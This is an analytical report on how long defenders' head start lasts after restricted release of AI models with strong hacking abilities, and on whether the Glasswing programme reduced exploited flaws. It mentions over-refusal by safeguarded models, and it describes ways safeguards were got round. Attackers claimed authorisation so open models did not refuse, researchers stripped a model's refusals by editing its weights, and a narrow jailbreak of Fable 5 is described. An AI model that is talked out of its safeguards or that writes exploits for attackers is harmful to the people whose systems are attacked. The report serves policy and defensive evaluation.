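When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June, it expected many other AI companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. It did not explain how it arrived at that range.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag instead of forecasting it. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models the institute had already tested. For each open model, AISI looked for a closed one that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February, and V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. In The Last Ones, the simulated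 company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. V4-Pro lagged by more than that in the simulated network, where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model of its time. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has few of them.

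CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which again implies a lag of four months. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, puts the general lag, not specific to cybersecurity, at about four months too. But the closed models that AISI found open models had matched all predated Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned against using this result to predict how soon open models would repeat the jump those two had made.

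*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives evidence on how long the head start lasts. It tested a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish by 27 July. Kimi K3 took over a whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview in April. It was much weaker at writing exploits. Given 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

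GLM-5.3 came closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic later tested it against Mythos Preview, and Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) gives the results. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.ai's own scores, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covers tests by the security firm Irregular.

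| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known V8 flaws | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Overall score on the same benchmark, ExploitBench | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Finding and confirming flaws in source code (CyberGym) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Multistage attacks | Irregular | 3 of 13 completed at least once | Still behind the leading models |

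A difference of six successes in 410 attempts is too small to separate the two models, so on this test an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview. Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on open competitors, but publishing a near-tie with a free model also makes its own product look less impressive. If Z.ai kept to its two weeks, anybody could download GLM-5.3 from 28 August, 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and 87 days after Anthropic predicted that "many" companies would catch up in 6 to 12 months. The forecast was about many companies, so one company catching up early doesn't refute it, but a single freely available model is enough to end defenders' head start.

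How much of the head start was left by September depended on the skill, and for finding flaws there was probably none. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in November the Israeli security firm A Security tested GLM-5.3 and a small DeepSeek model on planted flaws in web applications. Both matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test included no Anthropic models. At writing exploits, open models had caught up with April's best closed model but not June's. Closed models were still better at long attacks.

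Copying may explain some of this speed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on those models' answers. The claim remains unproven, and Z.ai did not respond. If it is true, release dates affect the lag directly, because a competitor can't collect answers from a model it can't use. Theft of a model would be worse, since the thief would not have to train anything.

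Attackers also need time to start using a new model, but apparently not much. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes a campaign in August and September in which one person or a small team used GLM-5.2 and two DeepSeek V4 models to attack 19 organisations and broke into ten. GLM-5.2 had been out for two or three months. The attackers told the models that the work was authorised, and none refused. The attackers mostly used weak passwords, badly configured accounts and publicly known flaws, so a longer head start for searching source code would have protected few of the victims.

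### The intervals for Mythos and Astra

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, 63 days later, on 9 June. A week before that release, Anthropic still considered its safeguards too weak.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that by the 9th Anthropic had safeguards in place, which it had deliberately set to catch too much at first, and that its own staff and outsiders had tried to break them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that this testing took thousands of hours over the weeks before launch and involved the US government and AISI. The safeguards must therefore have existed in some form when Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it had yet to develop them. The last test results may have been good enough to change the company's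 mind, but neither account identifies a result that did.

The standard also seems to have changed. On 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards that would "prevent" misuse. On 12 June it claimed that its safeguards "greatly reduce the likelihood" of misuse, and it thought somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

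The 63 days also overstate the time that most partners had. The 150 organisations that Anthropic admitted on 2 June first had to meet its security requirements, so they had the model for at most a week before the public got Fable 5 on 9 June. Their head start continued after that because Fable 5's safeguards still kept its hacking abilities from most attackers. It ended for some purposes in late August, when GLM-5.3's weights were due. That gave partners admitted in April almost five months and those admitted in June less than three.

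The delay of GPT-6 Astra was different. In August the company warned that the model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level and slowed the release. According to OpenAI, it used the time to pause some training, secure its own systems, teach the model to refuse more harmful requests and test the results. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI mentioned outside testing of the safeguards but not outside defenders using Astra to repair software. It planned to extend the advanced cyber functions from its first testers to the Daybreak Blue tier, but by November Blue members still had Astra only with its standard safeguards.

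During this period, while OpenAI was testing Astra on 20 recently disclosed V8 flaws, the model found two previously unknown ones and used them in an attack. OpenAI was still reporting them to the maintainers when it published the announcement. Any resulting repairs were a by-product of the evaluation, and defenders outside the company had little or no head start with Astra itself.

### One flaw against the clock

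Suppose that defenders get a model on day 0, find a serious flaw on day 10, and someone confirms it by day 20. Anthropic reported in May that high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, so the fix would be ready on day 34. If the developer had promised a 30-day head start, the same length as the government's review under the June executive order, it would have released the model four days before the fix was ready.

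A finished fix may also have to wait for the next version of the program. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examined 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and found a median wait of 19 days, which it described as fast for the industry. If the two weeks end when the fix enters the public code, users can install it on day 53. Suppose also that users update slowly, with the number of unpatched machines halving every 30 days.

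| Head start ends | Latest discovery with a fix ready in time | Latest discovery with an update released in time | Machines still open to the day-10 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | Day 6 | None | 100% |
| Day 63 (Fable 5's release) | Day 39 | Day 20 | 79% |
| Day 143 (GLM-5.3's weights due) | Day 119 | Day 100 | 12.5% |

If the number of unpatched machines halved every three days instead, only about 10 per cent would still be unpatched on day 63. Browsers that update themselves may come close to that rate, but hospital equipment will take much longer to patch.

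The table applies the average repair time to every flaw, but disclosure rules allow much longer. Under the usual 90-day deadline, a maintainer who hears of a flaw on day 20 has until day 110 to fix it, well after Fable 5's release. When many reports arrive together, maintainers also take longer to reach the later ones.

The 19 days between the fix and the release matter more once attackers have a good model, because the fix is visible in the public code. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the public code changes made after it. The model picked out the security fixes and built an attack that stole files from anyone who visited a web page. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each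 time at a cost of about $1,000. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

In the example, an attacker with GLM-5.3 could have a working attack by day 36, more than two weeks before users could install the fix. The period between those dates is about the worst time for a developer to end the head start, because the maintainers have already revealed the flaw but nobody can yet protect a machine by updating it.

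A head start can also end early for a single flaw. Over a few months in 2026, several researchers used AI models to develop an attack on PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On 20 October the PHP team announced an emergency update for the next day to fix the two critical flaws involved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Hackening*, reports that the secret got out more than six hours early and that Amazon had seen attacks from 17 October. He also relays Dan Lorenc's account that his team, knowing only that something was wrong in PHP, found the same problem that night with a one-line prompt. The original researchers had used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on general sale. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* reports that Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws after the announcement.

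### Ending it on a fixed date

A developer can announce in advance that restricted access will last, say, 90 days. Everyone can then check whether the developer kept its promise, and the developer can't prolong the restriction to favour its partners. Maintainers can plan their releases around the date, and ordinary users know how long they will wait.

The developer has to choose the date before anyone knows how many flaws the model will find. Z.ai allowed two weeks, which is as long as the average repair of a single flaw, not counting the time to find and confirm the flaw or install the fix. Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to strengthen its controls, but these do little once the weights are public. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its weights, and the model could still do most of its normal tasks.

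A fixed period can also be too long. If a similar open-weight model appears on day 40 of a 90-day period, the remaining 50 days hinder defenders outside the programme more than attackers. The announcement should therefore include the conditions that would end the period early.

### Ending it at a repair target

The head start is meant to give defenders time to fix flaws, so a developer could delay the release until they have fixed a set share of them. This would keep attention on repair, the slowest part of the work, and give the developer a reason to pay for it.

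The share is hard to define. A target of "all reported flaws" would be hopeless, because the number of reported but unpatched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard tripled between May and November. A developer could also meet such a target by reporting fewer flaws, or ones that are easier to fix. A workable target would cover only severe flaws reported in listed programs before a cut-off date, and would be measured by how many users had installed the fixes.

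Even then, the developer might reach the target too late. Suppose it waits until 90 per cent of machines have the fix for the day-10 flaw. If the number of unpatched machines halves every 30 days, the wait lasts about 100 days from the update's release, until day 153. GLM-5.3's weights were due ten days earlier. If the number halved every three days instead, the developer would reach the target around day 63. The rule therefore works for a browser but not for software that is updated slowly. One unresponsive maintainer could also delay a model that millions of people want for other work.

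### Ending it when safeguards hold

Anthropic and OpenAI both made general release depend on their safeguards. This benefits ordinary users, who can use the model for medicine or programming as soon as the developer can block attacks, even if much software is still unrepaired. It also lets vetted defenders keep a lead after release, because they get functions that the public doesn't.

"Proof" is too strong a word, however, because testers can show only that they have found no universal jailbreak, not that none exists. Even if testers found a universal jailbreak once per 1,000 hours on average, 3,000 hours of testing would turn up nothing about one time in twenty. At that rate, ten thousand equally skilled outsiders spending an hour each would find ten on average. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Few of them are skilled attackers, but those who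 are can spend far more than an hour.

OpenAI's safeguards can also fail. In its jailbreak tests, Astra itself refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers and monitoring can also block requests that the model doesn't refuse, so the overall protection is better than this, but OpenAI's announcement gives no combined rate.

Somebody also has to decide how much failure is acceptable. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access. Anthropic understood the reason to be a narrow jailbreak, essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that the same standard would halt almost every new model in the industry. Anthropic was probably right that no developer could prevent every jailbreak.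 But a company that sets its own standard, runs much of the testing and profits from the release is a poor final judge, and a government that acts on unpublished evidence isn't clearly a better one. An independent tester could apply criteria the developer had published before the results came in.

Above all, safeguards on one model don't stop attackers from using another. Even if the safeguards on Fable 5 and Astra had never failed, attackers would still have had access to GLM-5.3.

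### Competitors and the cost of waiting

Under any of these rules, a developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic went from having no adequate safeguards to a general release just as rivals were approaching Mythos Preview's level, and Fable 5 cost twice as much as its Opus models. No public evidence shows that competition decided the release date, but competition does give every developer a reason to judge its own safeguards generously.

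Moonshot limited the danger another way, by removing cybersecurity material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This reduced the model's score on finding and exploiting flaws from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The failure rate doubled, but the model still succeeded four times in five. Moonshot says it aims to avoid open releases that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", so it can release more capable models each time a competitor advances that frontier.

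Some observers think the wait was unnecessary. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, since GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and little had happened. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written after the PHP flaws and other incidents in October, he largely stands by this but admits he is nervous about it. However, defenders had spent the months from April to August repairing software, so a quiet September can't show what would have happened if the weights had become public before those repairs.

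The wait also hurt ordinary users, who went 63 days without a model that, by Anthropic's account, outperformed its competitors at science, programming and office work. Safeguards inconvenience users less than a wait does, but for longer. Anthropic acknowledged complaints that Fable 5 blocked too much, and OpenAI warned that Astra might stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security.

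A developer of a closed model can use different rules for different decisions. It could release the general version once independent testers find that the safeguards meet a published standard, and use repair targets to decide where to send money and engineers. It could end the partners' exclusive access to the cyber functions on a fixed date, after which any vetted defender could apply. If an open-weight model reached the same level before that date, the developer would do best to admit other vetted defenders at once, since attackers could then get similar capabilities without its permission.

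The publisher of an open-weight model can release it only once and can't take it back. Users can remove the model's safeguards, so they are a weak reason to end the wait. The publisher would have to base the timing on software repairs, set a latest release date in case repairs stall, and give defenders the model before publishing its weights.

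## Checking whether the protection worked

A hardening programme succeeds if it leaves running systems with fewer flaws that attackers can use, and fewer attacks succeed as a result. Both are hard to observe. A developer knows how many flaws its model has found, but it can't see whether a hospital has installed the fix, and nobody records attacks that didn't happen. Most published results are therefore counts from earlier stages of the work, such as the number of flaws found.

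### Measures of success

The German security firm SRLabs warns that risk falls only when deployed systems have the fixes, so a count of vulnerabilities does not show whether the protection worked. The table ranks the available measures by how close they come to the goal, closest first.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks, compared with the number expected without the programme | Victims miss or hide attacks, and the expected number is an estimate |
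| Share of running systems with the flaw fixed or blocked | Covers only flaws that somebody knows about |
| Flaws that attackers are known to have exploited | One flaw may harm a single victim or a million |
| Fixes released | Users may not install them, and some don't work |
| Flaws disclosed publicly | One CVE can cover a hundred bugs |
| Flaws confirmed | Most may still be open |
| Suspected flaws | Some are false or duplicates |

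The number of open findings on a company's list is even less reliable, because the company can shorten the list without fixing anything. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026) describes a survey by the security company ProjectDiscovery, in which nearly half of the security teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees closed findings or lowered their priority without fully checking them. Of the teams that did this, 57 per cent said at least three in four of the findings they did check were real.

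Counts of released fixes also slightly overstate protection, because some fixes are broken. According to ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* (2026), the security firm Terra Security found that the share of open-source fixes reported as broken within 90 days rose from below 0.5 per cent to 2.3 per cent after March 2026. Some of that rise may be due to closer inspection, since researchers now use AI to look for mistakes near each new fix.

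The best evidence on installation comes from outside the hardening programmes. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, Verizon's 2026 breach study found that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, up from 32 the year before. Even the best organisations fixed only 30 to 40 per cent of cases in the first week. Verizon's breach data end in November 2025, before Mythos Preview, so these figures are a baseline. The median number of catalogued flaws that an organisation had to patch also rose, from 11 to 16. If more patches make installation slower, a programme that produces thousands of them could undo part of its benefit.

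Some of the delay is deliberate. In a September 2026 survey for the security company Chainguard, 66 per cent of security leaders at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue admitted leaving serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched*. Many of them said patching disrupted operations too much.

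Tuskira, another security company, estimated that businesses install a fix three to five months after someone privately reports the flaw to an open-source maintainer (Help Net Security, *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*, 2026). At that pace, if a flaw was reported in early June, businesses would install the fix between September and November. The weights of GLM-5.3, the open model that matched Mythos Preview on one exploit-writing test, were due before then, in late August. Tuskira and Chainguard both sell products for this problem, so their figures deserve some caution.

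### Anthropic's October totals

When Anthropic merged Glasswing into its wider programme on 6 October, it announced that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the total, about a quarter, had been rated high or critical, and that share may rise as people rate the rest.

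CNA reports that the data came from a survey of a limited number of partners and that Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. If "impact" means the number of flaws, the total would be more than 670,000. Anthropic already knew its own findings, so nearly all of the additional flaws would have to come from partners outside the survey or from work after July.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 200 partners answered. They would have found an average of 3,225 flaws each. If the other 160 had found as many each, the total for all 200 would be five times the total for those who answered. If the others had averaged a quarter as many, it would be only twice as high.

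The second case is more likely if the largest software companies answered, because a few companies account for most findings. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) counted the flaws publicly disclosed in the products of 13 early Glasswing members. Google and Microsoft accounted for about two-thirds of those disclosed from June to September. In addition, about three-quarters of all partners joined only in June, so they had less than two months to find anything before the survey period ended. But if Google or Microsoft didn't answer, five could be too low. The multiplier is a guess without the number of respondents and some idea of their size.

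The figure of 129,000 could also include duplicates, since several partners may have found the same flaw in a library they all use. It is also much larger than the public record, as Mosk's figures imply that the 13 firms disclosed roughly 8,900 flaws from April to September. But repaired flaws can be missing from that count, because most partners aren't among the 13, flaws in a bank's private systems usually get no CVE, and one CVE can cover many bugs (Mozilla put 316 Firefox bugs into three).

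Neither CNA's nor Help Net Security's account of the October announcement gives the number of flaws the partners fixed. In April, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on the vulnerabilities fixed, as far as it could disclose them. Its May update did this for open-source software but not for the partners' own code. In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust figures it would not explain.

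Anthropic does publish a ledger of its own open-source findings. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined it in November, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports his results. Of 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419, which left 5,276. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since September, but only 15 more flaws had been marked as fixed.

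The magazine compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 suspected flaws, most of which had never reached a maintainer. The fixes are about 4 per cent of the valid entries. Anthropic's dashboard, with the same date, lists 629 flaws as patched. The ledger may lag because it gives most details of a flaw only when the flaw's disclosure period ends. Garrity is right that the two sets of figures are hard to reconcile.

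He also argues against Glasswing on the grounds that attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws. That could be a sign of failure, if attackers would never have found the flaws, or of success, if defenders fixed them first. To tell which, researchers need to compare the results with software that didn't get the same help.

### A comparison of firms with and without access

Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, made such a comparison between 13 Glasswing firms and 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude from all its models. The Glasswing firms are the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. For each firm, he counted the flaws in its products that became public each month from October 2025 to September 2026.

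He used a method called difference-in-differences. It measures how much the Glasswing firms changed after they got access, then subtracts the change at the Chinese firms over the same months. His equation, in words, is

log(1 + flaws) = the firm's usual level + the month's general level + *β* × access + error.

The first term accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft disclosing far more flaws than a small router maker, and the second accounts for anything that affected all firms equally in a given month. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it joined and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the extra change in disclosures at firms with the model. The logarithm makes this a proportional change, and adding 1 keeps months with no flaws in the calculation. If disclosures tripled at the Glasswing firms and rose by half at the Chinese firms, the estimated effect of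 access would be a doubling.

Mosk estimated *β* at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms. The 95 per cent range runs from about 46 to 229 per cent. He also varied the comparison:

| Comparison | *β* | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | 0.784 | +119% |
| The same, with data from 2024 and a separate trend for Glasswing firms | 0.687 | +99% |
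| The same as the first, with other changes since February 2026 separated out | 0.486 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% |
| Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch a year earlier | −0.034 | −3% |

The last row is reassuring, because the method finds no effect where there was nothing to find.

These percentages describe the typical firm, and total disclosures grew faster. The average Glasswing firm went from 29 disclosed flaws a month to 116. A version of Mosk's model that gives large firms more weight implies that the Glasswing firms' disclosures roughly tripled relative to those of the Chinese firms, mainly because Google's and Microsoft's grew so much.

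Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150 per cent, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely without an account roughly doubled. "High-impact" is a broad category here, covering every flaw whose potential damage is above the median. Disclosures of flaws that can be found only by understanding how the software should behave, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as disclosures of memory errors, which a model can confirm by making a program crash.

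The flaws also seem to be new discoveries. If the firms had been publishing an old backlog, the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw should have grown, but it fell from 75 days to 22.

As far as Mosk could measure, repairs did not slow down. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to software makers, records when it sends each report and when the fix comes out. Mosk's estimate for these reports rules out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent at the Glasswing firms. But his data include only flaws that the makers fixed and disclosed, so a growing backlog of unfixed flaws could go unnoticed. Mosk points out that partners had reported far more serious flaws by May than his estimate of extra disclosures could account for.

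### How much of the increase is due to Mythos

Only 13 firms had access, so a few unusual ones could distort the result. Mosk left out each firm in turn, and the estimate stayed between 0.691 and 0.872. He also calculated the estimate's uncertainty in twelve ways, most of them designed for small groups, and the range excluded zero in eleven. The evidence for an increase is therefore fairly strong, but its cause is less certain.

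Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software makers rather than a random sample, and these firms could afford to expand their searches for flaws anyway. The Chinese firms in the sample are much smaller, and five of them, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two-thirds of the group's flaws.

China's disclosure rules are also stricter, but they have been in force since 2021, so they can't by themselves explain a change in April 2026. Mosk looked for signs that the authorities had tightened them and found none. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch than before, and outside researchers were credited with finding more flaws in Chinese products. No public data can reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database. A smaller distortion is visible in the numbers from VulDB, a private service that issues many of the CVE numbers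 for Chinese products. It issued 172 in April but only 18 in July, which lowered the Chinese count and made the Glasswing increase look larger.

The comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Intel and several banks, avoids the problem of Chinese rules. Its estimate is 0.339, much lower than the 0.784 from the comparison with Chinese firms, and the 95 per cent range runs from a slight fall to a doubling. But this comparison ends in May, because some of the 26 firms may have got access in June. The shorter period may explain most of the gap, since the comparison with Chinese firms also gave low monthly estimates for the first two months of access, at 0.24 and 0.52.

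Other AI tools are a more serious complication. Chinese firms couldn't use any of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. When Mosk added a separate term for whatever had changed at the Glasswing firms since February, the estimate for Mythos fell to 0.486. The February term probably includes some of Mythos's own effect, because partners were already using Mythos in March. But it doesn't remove the effect of later tools, such as OpenAI's Daybreak, which arrived in May.

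Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32, which is strong evidence that access mattered. But those credited to outsiders rose from 18 to 54, a larger increase that makes up about two-fifths of the total rise. Some of these outsiders worked at other organisations that may have had Mythos, but finds also tripled among individual researchers with no listed employer, who generally had to rely on public models. Much of the growth in disclosures would therefore probably have happened without early access. Mosk's 120 per cent is best read as the combined effect of Mythos, other American AI tools and the attention that these companies' software attracted.

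Epoch AI found a similar surge without a comparison group. It counted the high and critical CVEs reported by 21 large software organisations. The June count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Mythos Preview was announced. Epoch AI cautions that greater interest in looking for bugs may have caused part of the increase.

Its list includes Oracle, which was not a launch partner. According to Mosk's data, Oracle's disclosures rose from 28 a month before April to 719 a month from June to September. The Next Web reported that Oracle had moved from quarterly to monthly patches. That change can distort the count for a single month, but it can't explain this increase, since four months at the old rate would have produced about 112 flaws and Oracle disclosed almost 2,900. Oracle may have joined Glasswing in June, when Anthropic kept the new members' names secret, or it may have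 used another model. Outsiders don't know which, so they can't tell whether Oracle's increase is evidence for early access or against the need for it.

### Whether attackers exploited fewer flaws

Before the launch, attackers were known to have exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Mosk found that this share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The share can fall even if no attacks are prevented, so the drop alone doesn't show that the hardening programme worked.

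Suppose the firms used to disclose 1,000 flaws over some period, and attackers exploited 14 of them. With a better model, the firms disclose 3,000, but no attacker was using any of the extra 2,000.

| | Disclosed | Exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| After access, no attacks prevented | 3,000 | 14 | 0.47% |
| After access, half of the attacks prevented | 3,000 | 7 | 0.23% |

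In the second row, attackers exploit as many flaws as before, and the share falls by 0.93 points only because the total is larger. That is almost exactly the fall Mosk measured.

Mosk draws the same conclusion from the actual counts. Neither the number of exploited flaws nor the number of zero-days changed detectably compared with the 26 large non-Chinese firms. Zero-days here are flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they became public, so their number should eventually fall if defenders are finding flaws before attackers can use them. Mosk notes that before the launch, attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used in these months, so any effect would come later.

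The unchanged count is still mildly good news. Attackers can learn about a flaw once it is published, and the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds. An industry scoring system rated the new flaws just as likely to be exploited as earlier ones. Attacks could therefore have increased, but Mosk found no sign that they did.

But his test could have missed a moderate change. The 13 firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The comparison of counts covers only flaws published up to the end of May, so a fall of a quarter would mean about three fewer exploited flaws, which chance alone could easily produce. The 95 per cent range for the change runs from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of almost two-fifths. Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive rather than established".

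The timing limits the test even more. The three-month windows for flaws published in April and May had closed by the end of August, just as GLM-5.3's weights were due, so the test covers a period when most attackers had nothing as good as Mythos Preview. Defenders needed the head start for the period after that, and only later data can show whether their repairs prevented attacks then.

### What happened to software left out

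Protecting some software might push attackers towards the rest. Mosk did not test for this, and such a shift could even look like success under his method. If attackers moved from Microsoft's products to Chinese routers, exploitation would fall at the Glasswing firms relative to the Chinese ones, although the total harm might be the same. His data contain only eight Chinese flaws that attackers exploited within three months, too few to reveal a shift. Evidence for Chinese products also arrives late, with the first sign of exploitation coming a median of 175 days after publication, compared with zero days for Glasswing firms.

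There is better evidence of a small benefit to excluded software. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code that year reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it than researchers who had never worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese firms' code, and they were no more likely to stop working.

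Mosk says the researchers moved to code with less competition because the firms' own teams were now finding the flaws first. But part of the decline may have begun in 2025. Outsiders with no credits in 2024 also quadrupled their finds in the Glasswing firms' products, so these newcomers may have helped drive the researchers away.

The effect on other software was modest in absolute terms. The 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on Glasswing code used to find about 20 flaws a month in other software together, so increasing that two and a half times added about 30 a month. By comparison, firms outside the Glasswing and Chinese groups disclosed more than 3,000 flaws a month before the launch.

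Excluded organisations probably gain more from shared code. The teams behind Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE package other people's software into versions of Linux. According to Mosk, their security teams had no access to the model but still shipped fixes for Glasswing flaws after a median of one day, the same as before. A hospital that runs one of these systems could therefore get the fix almost at once.

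Some fixes must go through more steps to reach users. In Tuskira's example, a single flaw in ImageMagick, an image-processing program, can affect 18 or more packages built from the same code, and each package needs its own update. When Tuskira examined Anthropic's open-source findings, about 95 per cent of the reported flaws had no public advisory, and most companies start serious work on a flaw only after an advisory appears. None of these figures covers the specialised software in water plants and hospitals, where it matters most who was left out.

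### What to record before access begins

Many of these uncertainties exist because nobody collected or published the relevant information at the start. In April, VulnCheck tried to identify the flaws that Glasswing had found, but Anthropic had published no complete list. VulnCheck searched the CVE database for "Anthropic" and got 75 records, of which only 40 credited the company's researchers or their associates. Most of the others described flaws in Anthropic's own products.

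Before it gives anyone access, a developer should record:

- which organisations will get the model, the date each can first use it, and which comparable ones will not
- how many flaws each of them found, fixed and disclosed per month over the previous year or two, and how many of those attackers exploited
- what existing public models find in the same code, so that later findings can be credited to the right tool
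- how quickly users install each program's updates
- what will count as a verified flaw, a duplicate and a fix
- which results it will publish, and when

For each flaw found later, the record should include the dates of discovery, confirmation, report, fix and release, and whether a model, a person or an actual attack revealed the flaw. Knowing how each flaw was found would have helped Mosk, because a flaw that a model finds by scanning is inherently less likely to be one that attackers are already exploiting.

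Partners may want to keep the flaws in their software secret, but they can give their records to an independent body that publishes only totals. If the developer requires them to agree to this before they get access to the model, it doesn't have to rely on a survey afterwards.

Anthropic's ledger is a good model for part of this. It lists hashes like those the company published in April, so that outsiders can check later reports against them. Anthropic marks withdrawn findings and duplicates but never removes a hash. But the ledger covers only Anthropic's own open-source search. It also went without an update from 22 May until late summer, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

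When the developer has more suitable applicants than it can admit at once, it could also make the comparison fairer by drawing lots for the order in which they join. The early and late groups would then differ only by chance, which would remove most doubts about selection. The most critical organisations could still go first without a draw.

Finally, the developer should keep a copy of the code from before the search. When attackers obtain a similar model, a tester can run that model on the old copy and check how many of the flaws it finds are gone from the current version. If 70 of 100 flaws are gone and 80 per cent of machines run the current version, defenders have removed about 56 per cent of what such an attacker could have used. The tester should do the same with programs outside the scheme for comparison, since ordinary maintenance removes flaws too. For open-source projects, the code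 from April 2026 is still public, so researchers could already try this with GLM-5.3. They would have to account for flaws the model may have learned about from published fixes.
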